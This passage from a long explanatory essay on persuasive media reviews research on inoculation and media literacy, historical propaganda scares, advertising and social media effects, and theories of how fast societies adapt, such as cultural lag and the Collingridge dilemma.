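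People often fail to recognize persuasion, so this theory gives only limited reason to hope that societies will adapt on their own. Margaret Campbell and Amna Kirmani found in 2000 that people busy with another task were less likely to suspect a salesperson's motives than people who were only watching. Persuaders also change their methods, for example by designing online advertisements to resemble news articles. When researchers showed people such advertisements, fewer than one in ten recognized them as advertising, even though the pages carried a disclosure.

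Learning about a tactic also helps people more when they think they need the help. In 2002 Brad Sagarin, Robert Cialdini and colleagues taught students to tell advertisements with genuine experts from those with actors or celebrities posing as experts. Students tended to assume that only other people fell for such tricks. The lesson protected them much better when the researchers first showed them that they had been fooled themselves. In one experiment, trained students also found the advertisements with real experts more persuasive, so the training had not simply made them hostile to advertising.

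### Inoculation

The psychologist William McGuire began his experiments around 1960 with beliefs that hardly anyone questions, such as the advice to brush one's teeth after every meal. He called them cultural truisms and reasoned that people would be bad at defending them because they had never had to. Fransen (2023) explains that a weak counterargument is supposed to work like a vaccine, by motivating people to produce arguments for what they believe, which help them resist a stronger attack later.

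In the first of these experiments, McGuire and Demetrios Papageorgis measured the beliefs of 130 college students on a 15-point scale. Students who read no attack on a truism averaged 12.6, and those who read an attack without preparation averaged 6.6. Students who first read arguments supporting the truism did only slightly better, averaging 7.4 after the attack. Those who first read weak objections along with their refutations averaged 10.3. In a later paper, McGuire (1961) predicted that supporting arguments, though of little use by themselves, would add to the protection when students also read refutations.

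The refutations worked even against objections the students had not seen before, which suggested that they had learned something more general than a set of answers. In 2010 John Banas and Stephen Rains combined several decades of inoculation studies and found that inoculated people were, on average, 0.43 standard deviations more resistant to persuasion than people who received no treatment. This is a moderate effect, in which the average inoculated person would be more resistant than about two-thirds of the untreated group.

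The beliefs McGuire protected were mostly true, but his method doesn't require that. A cult could use it to prepare members for their relatives' objections. Modern prebunking tries to avoid this problem by teaching people about techniques, such as false choices and frightening language, instead of defending particular conclusions. This makes it the closest successor to the Institute's seven devices, except that people practice on weakened examples.

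In *Bad News*, an online game released in 2018, players run a fake news site and use such techniques to gain followers. Jon Roozenbeek, Sander van der Linden and colleagues also made short videos, and in 2022 they reported a test of them as YouTube advertisements. Within a day, 22,632 users answered a question that asked them to name the technique in a sample headline, and those who had seen a video did about five percentage points better. In a later test on Instagram, with about 375,000 British users, those shown a short video were 21 points better at recognizing emotional manipulation, and a difference was still detectable five months later. That result includes only people who chose to answer the quiz.

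The protection people gain from this training usually fades. A 2025 paper by Rakoen Maertens and colleagues reports five experiments with a total of 11,759 participants. The effects of inoculation by text or video could last about a month, while those of games wore off sooner. Participants seemed to lose their resistance as they forgot the lesson, and a short reminder slowed the loss.

### Discernment or distrust

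People can learn to recognize a persuasion technique without getting better at judging whether a story is true. In a study published in 2024, Gordon Pennycook and colleagues tested a prebunking video about emotional language in experiments with 7,286 Americans. Viewers became better at spotting the language, but the video improved their ability to tell true headlines from false ones only when it was combined with a reminder to think about accuracy.

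Researchers call the ability to tell true stories from false ones discernment. In its simplest form, it is the share of true stories people believe minus the share of false stories they believe. If a class believes 70 percent of true stories and 40 percent of false ones, its discernment is 30 points. A course that reduces belief in false stories to 30 percent and leaves belief in true ones unchanged raises discernment to 40 points. If a course instead reduces both by ten points, discernment stays at 30, and the class has only become more suspicious. The two courses would look equally successful on a test that used only false stories.

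General suspicion can do more harm than good, because most news is accurate. Suppose that 95 of 100 stories are true and five are false. The second course would lead students to reject, on average, 0.5 more of the false stories than before and 9.5 more of the true ones.

Lerner's complaint can therefore be tested, and some evidence supports it. In 2023 Ariana Modirrousta-Galian and Philip Higham reanalyzed published data on prebunking games and concluded that players had become more inclined to call any headline false, without getting better at telling true headlines from false ones. In 2024 Emma Hoes and colleagues tested fact-checks, media-literacy tips and similar measures on 6,127 people in the United States, Poland and Hong Kong. The measures reduced belief in false claims but also in true ones.

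The largest analysis so far is more favorable. In 2025 Almog Simchon, van der Linden and colleagues pooled 33 experiments on inoculation, with roughly 37,000 participants, and found that it improved discernment without increasing general suspicion. Some of these researchers had developed the games and videos, so an independent analysis would be more convincing, but they had far more data than the 2023 critics. On balance, indiscriminate distrust looks like a fault of some courses rather than an inevitable result of teaching people about manipulation.

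### Trials of media-literacy lessons

Media literacy is a broader subject that includes checking sources and understanding how news is made. In a 2024 meta-analysis of 49 experiments with 81,155 participants, Guanxiong Huang and colleagues found that media literacy training improved resistance to misinformation by an average of 0.60 standard deviations. Courses with several sessions worked better than single sessions. Many of the experiments tested people immediately, on material much like what they had just been taught, so the effect in schools is probably smaller.

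Brief lessons have had mixed results. Andrew Guess and colleagues gave Americans the tips for spotting false news that Facebook had shown its users. The share who thought false headlines were accurate fell from 32 to 24 percent, but trust in mainstream news also fell slightly. Part of the improvement in telling true news from false lasted several weeks. The same tips had no measurable effect on people in rural northern India. Sumitra Badrinathan tested an hour-long, in-home lesson with 1,224 households in Bihar state before India's 2019 election and also found no overall improvement. Supporters of the governing party became worse at identifying false stories that favored it.

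Longer teaching in the same state did work. In a study published in 2025, Priyadarshi Amar, Badrinathan and colleagues assigned lessons at random in 583 villages, where 13,500 students took part in a roughly four-month program, mainly on health misinformation. Students who were offered the lessons became better at separating true claims from false ones and relied less on unreliable sources. They still did better four months after the program, and the benefit extended to political stories that the lessons had not covered. Their parents, who had not been taught, had also improved.

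A trial in Uganda tested lessons on judging medical claims, like those that patent medicine sellers once printed in newspapers. Allen Nsangi and colleagues ran it in 120 primary schools, with more than 10,000 pupils, mostly aged 10 to 12. After one term, 69 percent of the children who had the lessons passed a test on judging such claims, compared with 27 percent of the others. A year later, 80 percent of the taught children and 52 percent of the others passed. The gap narrowed from 42 points to 28 because the untaught children had improved more.

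A parallel trial gave some of the pupils' parents a podcast on the same subject. At first 71 percent of the listeners passed, compared with 38 percent of other parents, but within a year their lead had shrunk to about eight points. The two trials differed in format and in the age of the audience, but they suggest that the effects of regular classroom lessons last longer than those of a recording.

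Both school trials measured answers to questions. Neither could show that pupils would later buy fewer useless medicines or resist a demagogue, which would take decades to observe. The response date for American lessons on propaganda is 1937, but there is no evidence for setting an effect date.

### Finland and other countries

Finland is the usual example of a country that teaches these skills throughout school. Media education entered its schools in the 1970s, and the curriculum in use since 2016 makes "multiliteracy" part of every subject. Pupils may examine misleading statistics in mathematics and propaganda posters in history. In Canada, Ontario made media literacy a required part of English classes in 1987, and Schiffrin counts 14 American states with media-literacy laws by 2020.

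Finland has come first in every edition of the Media Literacy Index, a ranking of mostly European countries by the Open Society Institute in Sofia. A country's score comes mainly from press freedom and educational results, with smaller contributions from measures such as how much people trust one another. The index does not test whether anyone can recognize propaganda, so Finland would rank high even if its media lessons achieved nothing.

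In 2024 the OECD, an organization of mostly rich countries, asked about 40,000 adults in 21 countries to judge whether claims in a simulated social media feed were true or false. Finns came first with 66 percent correct, compared with an average of 60 percent. That lead is small given Finland's reputation, and the current curriculum cannot have produced much of it, because children who started school at seven in 2016 were only 15 at the time.

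Older lessons may have contributed, but so may good schools, strong newspapers, a trusted public broadcaster and a language that few foreign propagandists speak well. Denmark and Norway share several of these advantages and also rank near the top of the index. Because every Finnish school follows the national curriculum, there is no comparison group, as with the Digital Services Act. The American states offer a better test because they are adopting their laws at different times. Researchers could compare students in early and late states, provided that schools teach what the laws require.

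### How long a school program takes to reach most adults

Even an excellent curriculum reaches the adult population slowly. Suppose that adults are aged 18 to 79, which makes 62 one-year age groups, and that all the groups are the same size. The number of years until half of all adults have the skill is

t = d + (0.5 × 62)/r

Here d is the number of years before the first taught pupils turn 18, and r is the share of pupils who learn the skill and keep it. If lessons start at age seven, d is 11. If every pupil learns and keeps the skill, the answer is 11 plus 31, or 42 years.

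| Program | First taught adults | Half of adults have the skill |
|---|---|---|
| One course at age 15, all pupils keep the skill | 3 years | 34 years |
| Lessons from age 7, all keep it | 11 years | 42 years |
| Lessons from age 7, four in five keep it | 11 years | 50 years |
| Lessons from age 7, all lose it 20 years after turning 18 | 11 years | Never; the share peaks at 32 percent |

On the second assumption, Finland's 2016 curriculum would reach half of adults in about 2058. This estimate leaves out migration and the years needed to train teachers. Counting pupils who were partway through school when the curriculum changed, and any parents who learn from their children, would make the date earlier.

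The last row of the table matters most, because no trial has followed pupils for nearly that long, 20 years. Media also change in that time. An American who studied radio speeches at 15 in 1938 was 29 when a third of households had a television. Lessons tied to one medium may be out of date before most adults have had them, which is an argument for teaching people to check evidence and sources instead of memorizing current persuasion tricks.

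Campaigns aimed at adults avoid the wait. The prebunking videos on YouTube cost about five cents per view, so showing one twice a year to each of roughly 260 million American adults would cost $26 million a year, though reaching the last of them would surely cost more per view. The campaign would have to continue indefinitely because the effect fades. Judging by the YouTube results, it would make people about five percentage points more likely to name a persuasion technique correctly.

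## Were these media as persuasive as people feared?

A school program that takes about 40 years to reach half of adults is a serious weakness only if persuasion does a lot of harm in the meantime. If a medium changes few minds, a society can respond slowly without much harm, and a hasty law may restrict speech for almost no benefit. Skeptics think that media have often changed few minds, and they have good evidence for several famous examples.

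### The "War of the Worlds" panic

On October 30, 1938, the CBS radio network broadcast Orson Welles's *War of the Worlds*, a play about a Martian invasion told partly through fictional news bulletins. The next day's newspapers said it had terrified the country. The BBC's *The Halloween myth of the War of the Worlds panic* quotes a *New York Times* headline, "Radio Listeners in Panic, Taking War Drama as Fact."

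Most Americans did not hear Orson Welles's 1938 radio play "The War of the Worlds." A ratings company telephoned 5,000 households that night, according to Jefferson Pooley and Michael Socolow in Slate (2013). Only 2 percent said they were listening to Welles's program or something similar, and none said they were listening to news. A popular comedy show was on at the same time, and several CBS stations had replaced the play with local programs.

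The main academic support for the claim that *The War of the Worlds* caused a panic came from Hadley Cantril, a Princeton psychologist and early board member of the Institute for Propaganda Analysis. In 1940 he estimated that six million people had heard the play and that about a million of them were frightened. He relied on a survey taken six weeks after the broadcast, when people had already read about the panic. He acknowledged that it gave an audience more than twice as large as any other measure, but defended it because it included homes without telephones. He also treated being frightened or excited as a sign of panic, though thrillers often frighten people who know they are fiction. According to The Daily Beast's *The War of the Worlds Panic Is a Myth*, the historian A. Brad Schwartz found that Cantril had deliberately oversampled frightened listeners.

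Cantril's own researchers asked six New York hospitals about the broadcast, and none had a record of a patient who came in because of it. *When Historians Traffic in Fake News* (Pooley and Socolow, 2018) concludes that, on a generous reading, fewer than 50 Americans were scared enough to run outside.

Newspapers had lost advertising to radio during the Depression, so they had a motive to portray radio as irresponsible. The chairman of the FCC soon responded to a panic that had barely happened by getting the networks to agree informally not to use fictional news flashes again. The agreement restricted very little speech.

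### Hitler's speeches

The Nazi Party's share of the vote rose from less than 3 percent in 1928 to more than 37 percent in July 1932, while Adolf Hitler traveled the country giving speeches. Many historians have inferred that the speeches helped cause the rise. To test this, Selb and Munzert (2018), in *Examining a Most Likely Case for Strong Campaign Effects*, collected records of 455 public appearances by Hitler between March 1927 and March 1933, with a total attendance of at least 4.5 million.

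Hitler chose where to speak, so the places he visited may have differed from the rest of Germany. Selb and Munzert therefore estimated how likely each area was to be visited, using the size of its electorate, how close the last election had been, its distance from an airfield, and other factors. They matched each visited area with an unvisited one that had been about as likely to be visited, and compared how the vote changed in each. They excluded places just outside a visited area from the comparison group, because people there might have attended the speech.

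Most of the estimated effects of Hitler's speeches on the vote were within one percentage point of zero, and few were statistically significant. The exception was the presidential runoff of April 1932. An emergency decree had limited the campaign to six days, and President Hindenburg did not campaign himself, while Hitler used a plane to make 21 appearances. IFLScience's *Hitler's inflammatory campaign speeches weren't the deciding factor in Nazi Party rise* puts his gain at one to two percentage points in the places he visited, though he lost the runoff.

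The study measures what a visit added to the rest of the Nazi campaign, such as leaflets and local meetings. Selb and Munzert acknowledge that speeches may also have raised money or attracted members. If news of a speech changed votes across Germany, the comparison would miss that effect, although the Nazis had little access to radio and their national newspaper had few readers. Even so, the results make it unlikely that Hitler's speaking ability was the main reason for his party's growth. Selb and Munzert point instead to mass unemployment, weak institutions and a lack of support for democracy.

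### Television advertising

*TV Advertising Effectiveness and Profitability* (Shapiro, Hitsch and Tuchman, 2021) estimated how television commercials affected the sales of 288 brands of packaged consumer goods. Advertisers buy as much as 80 percent of airtime well in advance, so the number of commercials shown in a particular city and week depends partly on which slots are available. The study compared sales when that number was higher or lower, after allowing for seasons, national trends and permanent differences between stores.

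It reports each effect as an elasticity, β, the percentage by which present and future sales rise when advertising rises by 1 percent. Doubling advertising therefore multiplies sales by about 2^β. The median β was 0.014, so a typical brand that doubled its advertising would sell about 1 percent more. Earlier reviews had reported averages above 0.15, which would mean a rise of about 11 percent or more. Two-thirds of the new estimates were not statistically different from zero, and for more than 80 percent of brands, an additional week of advertising cost more than it earned.

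Shapiro and colleagues suggest that researchers may have been more likely to publish large effects than small ones, and that managers may fear for their careers if they show that their own advertising loses money. But the Shapiro team's results apply mainly to familiar products that already advertise. Someone who has bought the same soft drink for years has little to learn from another commercial, while a false claim that a new pill cures cancer could persuade far more people.

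### Social media in the 2020 election

Before the 2020 American election, Meta let academics run large experiments on Facebook and Instagram. In one, some users saw posts in chronological order instead of the order chosen by an algorithm. These users spent much less time on the platforms but saw more political and untrustworthy content, according to George Washington University's *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* (2023). Other experiments showed users fewer reshared posts or fewer posts from like-minded sources. None of these changes affected people's political attitudes, according to the Niskanen Center's *Are claims that social media polarizes us overblown?*

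Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues (2024) recruited 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users for *The effects of Facebook and Instagram on the 2020 election*. They offered a random 27 percent of them $150 to stay off the platform for the six weeks before the election, and paid the others $25 to stay off for one week.

Leaving Facebook had almost no effect on turnout, on opinions about political issues or on whether people thought the election was legitimate. People who left knew less about recent news but may have become slightly better at rejecting false stories. They may also have become less likely to vote for Donald Trump, but the estimated effect, 1.16 percentage points of the two-party vote, fell just short of the significance threshold the researchers had set in advance.

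### Why people might be hard to fool

Hugo Mercier, a cognitive scientist, offers a general explanation for such results in *Not Born Yesterday* (2020). He argues that humans evolved to check what they hear against what they already believe and to consider who is speaking, because a listener who believed everything would be easy to exploit. According to Wilde's summary of the argument in *From Panic to Policy* (2024), people ignore most attempts by advertisers, politicians and propagandists to sway them, and their bigger problem is failing to accept what is true.

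Mercier's account fits the advertising and election studies well. But checking a claim against existing beliefs protects people only when those beliefs are sound. For example, a judge who already believed in witches had little reason to doubt a manual about them.

In *The Sisyphean Cycle of Technology Panics* (2020), the psychologist Amy Orben uses a four-stage cycle to explain why fears about new technologies recur. People first become worried about a new technology, usually because of its effect on children. Politicians gain attention by promising to act, but leave the search for answers to scientists. The scientists have little theory to build on, so they ask the same basic questions their predecessors asked about the last technology. A newer technology arrives before they have produced useful evidence, and the cycle starts again.

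In 1941 the pediatrician Mary Preston reported that more than half of the children she studied were severely addicted to radio and movie crime dramas. In 1954 the psychiatrist Fredric Wertham blamed comic books for juvenile delinquency, and his work helped bring about restrictive laws. Adolescent aggression remained a problem, and critics later blamed it on television and video games.

Orben's examples mostly concern children's health and behavior, so they are only indirect evidence about political persuasion. They show that public alarm is a poor guide to how dangerous a medium is, but not that every alarm is false. Orben warns that by the time conclusive evidence arrives, a technology may be so established that controlling it is slow and expensive.

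Wilde has similar doubts about foreign propaganda. He cites a study by Gregory Eady and colleagues that found no significant link between seeing Russian accounts on Twitter before the 2016 election and later changes in attitudes, polarization or voting. He also quotes the journalist Joshua Benton, who thinks most misinformation reaches people who are already misinformed or open to it.

Wilde worries more that governments will do damage in response. Officials who think voters are easy to fool may stop trying to earn their trust, and they can blame foreigners for problems that began at home. Democracies may also copy the methods they condemn, as when the US military reportedly created fake social media profiles. These risks are a good reason to demand evidence before acting. But Wilde also cites historical research suggesting that covertly spreading scandals about candidates may have changed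 election results, so one unsuccessful Twitter campaign doesn't show that all foreign propaganda fails.

### Small effects can still matter

An effect that looks negligible in a national survey can decide a close election. A Cato Institute brief on a study of Facebook and Instagram advertising in 2020 reports that an additional $1,000 of spending gained a party at most 30 net votes. Earlier research had found six for television. Joe Biden won Arizona that year by 10,457 votes. Gaining that many votes would have cost a campaign about $350,000 at 30 votes per $1,000, or about $1.7 million at the television rate. The cost per vote would rise as the campaign ran out of persuadable voters. Its opponent could also spend more in reply, so the danger is greatest when one side has far more access to the audience than the other.

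Averages can also hide large effects on a few people. If a message makes 2 percent of its audience 20 percentage points more likely to do what it urges and has no effect on anyone else, the average effect is 0.4 points, which is too small for most experiments to detect. The deactivation study, for example, could rule out only effects on turnout larger than about 1.6 points. Influencing 2 percent of an audience hardly matters when the message urges people to buy a different soap, but it matters a great deal when the message urges them to attack their neighbors.

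Nazi radio broadcasts increased denunciations most in cities with a history of antisemitic violence. This counts against a possible objection from skeptics, that people who already agree with a message would have acted anyway.

A medium can also change what people do without changing what they think. Germany's NetzDG seems to have reduced attacks on refugees, although attitudes toward refugees did not improve. The deactivation study offers some experimental support: people who left Facebook posted less about politics and signed fewer petitions, but their opinions stayed about the same. Petitioning is legitimate, though, and a measure that makes coordination harder will usually hinder peaceful groups as well as violent ones.

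Hitler's rallies may also have been less persuasive than people feared. In 1930 his visits reduced turnout by 2.4 percentage points and apparently lowered the Communist vote, but they did not change the Nazi vote. Selb and Munzert note that this fits accounts of Nazis using violence to keep their opponents from voting.

### What a short experiment can miss

The academics who led the Meta project did not conclude that social media has no influence on politics. They suggested in UT Austin's *First findings shed light on role of social media algorithms* (2023) that the experiments may have been too short, that the platforms had already been around for years, or that people had other sources of information.

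Small changes could add up. According to the deactivation study, Americans' dislike of the opposing party has grown by an average of 0.021 standard deviations a year since 1978. Leaving Facebook reduced it by an estimated 0.031 standard deviations, or about a year and a half of that growth. The estimate was not statistically significant after the researchers adjusted for testing many outcomes, and nobody knows whether the effect would grow over time. Social media can't have caused the first 25 years of the trend, because it didn't exist yet.

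An experiment on X suggests that turning off a feed algorithm may not undo its political effects. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned American users in 2023 to a chronological or an algorithmic feed for seven weeks. People who switched to the algorithmic feed became 4.7 percentage points more likely to prioritize issues that Republicans considered important, such as immigration and crime. Switching the algorithm off had no comparable opposite effect. The algorithm had led people to follow conservative activists, and they kept following them after they switched to the chronological feed.

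Meta's chronological-feed experiment only tested what happened when people stopped using the algorithm. If the algorithm's influence persists after people stop using it, the experiment could show no effect even if the algorithm had changed their views years earlier.

X's feed algorithm had small effects on users' political opinions. In PsyPost's *X's feed algorithm shifts users' political opinions to the right* (2026), one of the researchers puts them at 0.08 to 0.12 standard deviations but points out that they appeared after only seven weeks. The experiment found no effect on which party people identified with, though the University of St.Gallen's *Algorithm on X effects political views in the USA* suggests that party identity may take much longer to change.

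That is possible, but critics of any medium can make this argument indefinitely. Orben notes that people who doubted earlier panics were often told that the real effects would become clear only with time. A claim about slow change needs its own evidence, such as a comparison of places that adopted the medium years apart.

### When defenses make a medium look harmless

A medium may also seem weak because defenses are already working. Suppose it would, on its own, persuade 8 percent of the people open to its message, but rules and careful journalism prevent three-quarters of that effect. Researchers would measure a persuasion rate of 2 percent. If lawmakers concluded the defenses were unnecessary and removed them, the rate would rise to 8 percent.

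A similar problem affected the Meta experiments. During the study, the company made 63 emergency changes to Facebook's feed, some of them to limit false claims about voter fraud. These changes reduced misinformation in the ordinary feed, which was the comparison for the chronological one. The experiment therefore could not show how the chronological feed would have compared with the usual algorithm.

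Bavaria banned Hitler from speaking in public in March 1925, and most other large German states followed. Attendance at Nazi meetings fell and the party did badly in several state elections. This encouraged the view that Hitler was no longer a threat, and Bavaria lifted the ban in 1927. That view was wrong, but Bavaria may still have been right to lift the ban, since Hitler's later speeches won few votes.

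Anyone can use this argument to defend a useless rule, because the absence of harm could mean either that the rule prevented it or that it was never likely. To tell which explanation is right, we need a case where the defense changed but the medium stayed the same.

### Which harms are well established?

| Claim | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|
| One-sided radio changed votes and encouraged persecution | Strong for Germany in the 1930s and good for Coughlin's effect on votes |
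| A medium can do serious harm by influencing a small number of people | Good, from German radio, with weaker support from the witch trials |
| Advertising increases the use of harmful products | Fairly good for tobacco, although most of the studies are observational |
| Television advertising strongly affects what people buy | Doubtful for familiar brands |
| Social media feeds change opinions on current issues | One good experiment, on X, found a small effect |
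| Social media is a main cause of political polarization | Doubtful |
| Hitler's speeches brought the Nazis to power | Doubtful |
| Russian accounts on Twitter changed many votes in 2016 | Doubtful |
| A radio play caused mass panic in 1938 | Almost certainly false |

The time a society takes to adapt to a persuasive medium is a poor measure of the harm done in the meantime. American newspapers took about a century to lose their partisan slant, but many of their readers had chosen them for their politics, so the papers may have changed relatively few minds. The Nazis controlled German radio for only five weeks before the March 1933 election, but it still won them votes.

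## Have defenses been arriving faster, and what sets their speed?

The length of a delay is a poor guide to the damage, but a society that has learned to respond sooner is better prepared for the next medium. The table lists the dates for print, newspapers, advertising, radio and social media, in order of reach date.

| Case | Reach | Alarm | Response | Effect | Adaptation lag (years) | Alarm to effect (years) |
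|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Witch-hunting manuals, northern France | About 1520 | 1563 | 1588 | About 1611 | About 90 | About 50 |
| Party newspapers, US | About 1870 | About 1884 | 1923 | 1914–1920 | 45–50 | 30–36 |
| False advertising, US | About 1880 | 1905 | 1912 | 1914–1929 | 35–50 | 9–24 |
| Coughlin's broadcasts, US | About 1930 | 1938 | 1939 | 1940 | 10 | 2 |
| Political radio, Britain | About 1931 | 1923 | 1927 | Not measured | None | None |
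| Political radio, Germany | 1934 | 1924 | 1926 | 1930, lost in 1933 | −4 | 6 |
| Cigarette commercials, US | About 1952 | 1964 | 1967 | 1967–1968 | 15 | 3–4 |
| False news on social media, US | About 2009 | 2016 | 2016 | Not established | At least 17 | At least 10 |
| Hate speech on social media, Germany | About 2011 | 2015 | 2017 | 2018 | 7 | 3 |

The three cases before 1900 all have lags of 35 years or more. Among the later cases with a measured effect, the longest lag is 15 years. All of the improvement came between these two groups. From 1930 on, the lags are 10, −4, 15, at least 17 and 7 years, with no trend. The American cases, which at least share a legal system, follow the same pattern.

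Stricter tests lengthen the lags but do not remove the contrast. The gap in newspapers' political coverage took more than a century to close. The lag for false advertising is about 90 years if the early state laws did not work. Coughlin's effect on elections had disappeared only by 1972, 42 years after radio's reach date. For cigarettes, the lag is nearly 40 years if it starts with radio instead of television.

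Measured from the alarm date, the older lags shrink to between 9 and 50 years, and every measured effect since radio arrived came within six years. In three of the recent cases, most of the delay came before the alarm: 8 of the 10 years for Coughlin, 12 of about 15 for cigarettes, and 4 of 7 for German hate speech. On these figures, people took longer to recognize a harm than to act on it. The exception is false news in the United States, where at least ten years have passed since the alarm without a measured effect.

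The time from alarm to effect can look too short, though, because in hindsight it is easy to count from the complaint that led to action and dismiss earlier ones that did not. If the 1929 petition against cigarette advertising on radio counted as the alarm, the first measured effect would have come 38 years later, not three or four.

### How far to trust the trend

Nine cases chosen for their fame cannot establish a trend. Historians may have written little about a medium that people brought under control in five years without much argument, or about one whose harm nobody identified. The nine cases also leave out film, comic books and direct mail. The harms in them differ greatly, from the execution of innocent people to a newspaper's silence about an oil lease.

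Recent lags look short partly because long ones have not had time to finish. Social media reached a third of American adults around 2009, so none of its lags longer than 17 years can have ended yet. Suppose that half of all lags have always been ten years and the other half 50. The completed lags for old media would average 30 years. For social media, only the ten-year lags would have ended by now, so the average would be ten, and defenses would seem to arrive three times as fast even though their speed had not changed.

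Better measurement has a similar effect. Part of the evidence for the effect of Germany's NetzDG is a small fall in the toxicity of some users' tweets. Historians cannot detect that kind of change in the sixteenth century. Yet the Parlement of Paris was already rejecting 70 percent of the witchcraft death sentences it reviewed before 1600. If researchers could have measured small effects at the time, the Parlement's effect date might be 1588 or earlier, which would cut the lag to less than 70 years.

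Societies do not always need generations to adapt to persuasive media, since in several of these cases they adapted faster. But the cases give no good reason to expect the next lag to be shorter.

### What sets the speed

A chokepoint makes a rule easier to enforce. Coughlin needed stations to sell him airtime, and he was off the air within about a year of the broadcasters' code. Nobody could have stopped every party newspaper in America that way. But authorities may not use a chokepoint even when they have one. Every legal execution in northern France had to go through the courts, yet about 90 years passed before the Parlement had almost stopped approving death sentences for witchcraft.

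Persuaders can also own the chokepoint through which news reaches the public. As Tworek describes, 90 percent of German newspapers in 1926 had no correspondents in Berlin or abroad and depended on news agencies and similar services. Alfred Hugenberg, a nationalist media owner, offered struggling small papers subsidies if they subscribed to his agency, the Telegraph Union. Even papers that considered themselves nonpartisan then printed nationalist news, often without realizing it. In December 1929 the Prussian interior ministry tried to use its own control over official news against Hugenberg by cutting off three of his papers. He went to court, and his papers were receiving government news again in 1932.

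Honest competitors can speed up a law if they expect to profit from it. By the end of 1917, most states had a version of the advertising trade's 1911 model law against false claims, largely because publishers and advertising agents campaigned for it. No cigarette company could gain by telling customers the truth about smoking, because every company sold a similarly dangerous product. The first effective defense still came within four years of the Surgeon General's report, after a lawyer who had nothing to sell wrote to a television station.

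That lawyer, John Banzhaf, benefited from an agency and a rule that already existed. The FCC took only about six months to decide that the Fairness Doctrine, in force since 1949, applied to cigarette commercials. Germany's NetzDG likewise enforces 22 existing provisions of German speech law, so parliament did not have to decide again what counted as illegal. But an existing agency may help little if it has the wrong powers. In 1931, 17 years after Congress created it, the Federal Trade Commission still could not act against a deceptive advertisement that harmed only customers.

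Scandals can end a deadlock. Broadcasters had carried Coughlin's attacks for years, but they adopted their code within months of his speech defending Nazism after Kristallnacht. Facebook responded even faster to the 2016 American election, starting its fact-checking program five weeks later. Yet nobody has shown that Americans as a whole now believe fewer false stories, and Meta ended the program in the United States in 2025. The pressure to act after a scandal can fade before anyone knows whether the measure works.

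Legal protection of speech should slow any defense that removes messages. The two social media cases fit this pattern, because German law already prohibited some kinds of hate speech, while American law protects platforms from most lawsuits over what users post. Coughlin's removal is an exception, because the law barred the FCC from censoring him but let private stations refuse to sell him airtime. Weak protection also does not guarantee an effective defense. Weimar officials could ban newspapers, but the bans had no measurable effect on readership.

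None of the five explanations accounts for every case. But in all the fast cases, the people who controlled a chokepoint had a reason to use it. American station owners feared new federal rules in 1939, and in 1967 they could have lost their licenses for ignoring the FCC. German radio stations answered to the state, and platforms in Germany faced fines. Facebook and Twitter also had the power to limit false news in the United States, but by 2025 they were under political pressure to do less.

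This combination is a plausible but untested guess. Five conditions, each present or absent, can combine in 32 ways, and there are only nine cases, so some combination was likely to fit. Testing it properly would require media that were not used to form it.

### Ogburn's cultural lag

In 1922 the American sociologist William Ogburn called this kind of delay "cultural lag." He argued that material things, such as machines and factories, usually change before the customs, laws and institutions that help people adjust to them. The lag is the period of poor adjustment after the material change.

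Ogburn's main example was compensation for injuries at work. Under the common law, an injured worker generally had to show that the employer had been negligent, which caused few problems when tools were simple and accidents rare. Ogburn applied the accident rate of his own time to the 3.5 million men in American industry in 1870 and estimated that about 3,500 of them died in accidents at work that year. Most industrial states had laws providing automatic compensation by about 1915. He concluded that the need for these laws had arisen between 1850 and 1870 and that they had lagged behind it by about half a century.

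Germany had adopted a compensation plan in 1884, so the delay did not come from a lack of ideas. Ogburn pointed to other obstacles, including state legislatures that met only every two years. He also noted that the people who needed a change often belonged to a different class from those who had to approve it or pay for it. This second point fits patent medicines, whose customers needed protection from advertisements that newspapers were paid to print.

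Critics have attacked both the theory and how Ogburn tested it. Osborne, in *Cultural Lag Does Not Exist*, argues that Ogburn assumed society's parts should fit together, treated change as progress and chose his cases selectively. *Theoretical inertia in American sociology* argues that the idea stayed popular because it let social scientists take sides while appearing to measure something objectively. Brinkman and Brinkman are more sympathetic to the concept because it draws attention to how institutions adjust, which they say mainstream economics leaves out.

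Ogburn's own example, the law on workplace injuries, gives the critics some support. Judges adapted the law to industry early, but in employers' favor. From 1841, American courts developed new protections for employers, including a rule that they owed an injured worker nothing if a fellow worker's negligence had caused the accident. Calling the result a lag misrepresents a conflict of interests as slowness.

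The adaptation lag has a similar weakness, because someone must decide which harms a society should have prevented. A cardinal in 1560 could have measured the time from Luther's pamphlets to the Index of Forbidden Books and concluded that the Church had responded in about 40 years. Requiring evidence of harm to the public excludes the Index but still leaves some judgment about what counts as harm.

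Rules sometimes come before a technology has spread. Britain and Germany regulated radio before most households had one. Ogburn accepted that this could happen but thought it would take a very high degree of planning and prediction, whereas German officials acted on little more than a guess about what political broadcasts would do.

### The Collingridge dilemma

David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described a different difficulty in 1980. While a technology is new and easy to change, nobody knows enough about its harms to justify controlling it. But "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow," as Genus and Stirling quote him in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*. By then, people depend on the technology, and its owners have money and influence to lose.

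German radio fits the first half of the dilemma. In 1926 officials could regulate it easily because the industry was small, but they had no evidence of harm. Cigarette commercials fit the second half less well. They were worth roughly $225 million a year to broadcasters by 1970, and stations, networks and tobacco companies all fought the FCC's ruling that the other side must get free airtime. Yet the FCC had made that ruling within about three years of the Surgeon General's report.

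One reason for the difference may be that Collingridge studied technologies such as nuclear power, high-rise housing and large irrigation schemes, which take years to build and are expensive to change. A rule about what a station may broadcast is much easier to reverse. His dilemma probably applies better to decisions about who owns a medium and how it earns money, such as Britain's choice of a public monopoly funded by a license fee.

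He recommended choosing technologies whose mistakes are quick and cheap to correct, keeping alternatives available and continuing to look for problems after a technology is established. West Germany's decision to divide broadcasting among its states has some of these advantages, because a mistake in one state need not affect the whole country.

According to Genus and Stirling, some critics think Collingridge separated technology too sharply from the society that shapes it. They add that he did not explain how to decide whom a technology affects or how those people could gain influence over it. *Social Control of Technological Risks* describes the conflict between knowledge and control as common, which leaves room for exceptions. Control also depends on legal authority, administrative capacity and political support, which a government can gain late. The Federal Trade Commission had more power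 over advertising in 1938 than when Congress created it, although the industry had grown much larger.

### The pacing problem

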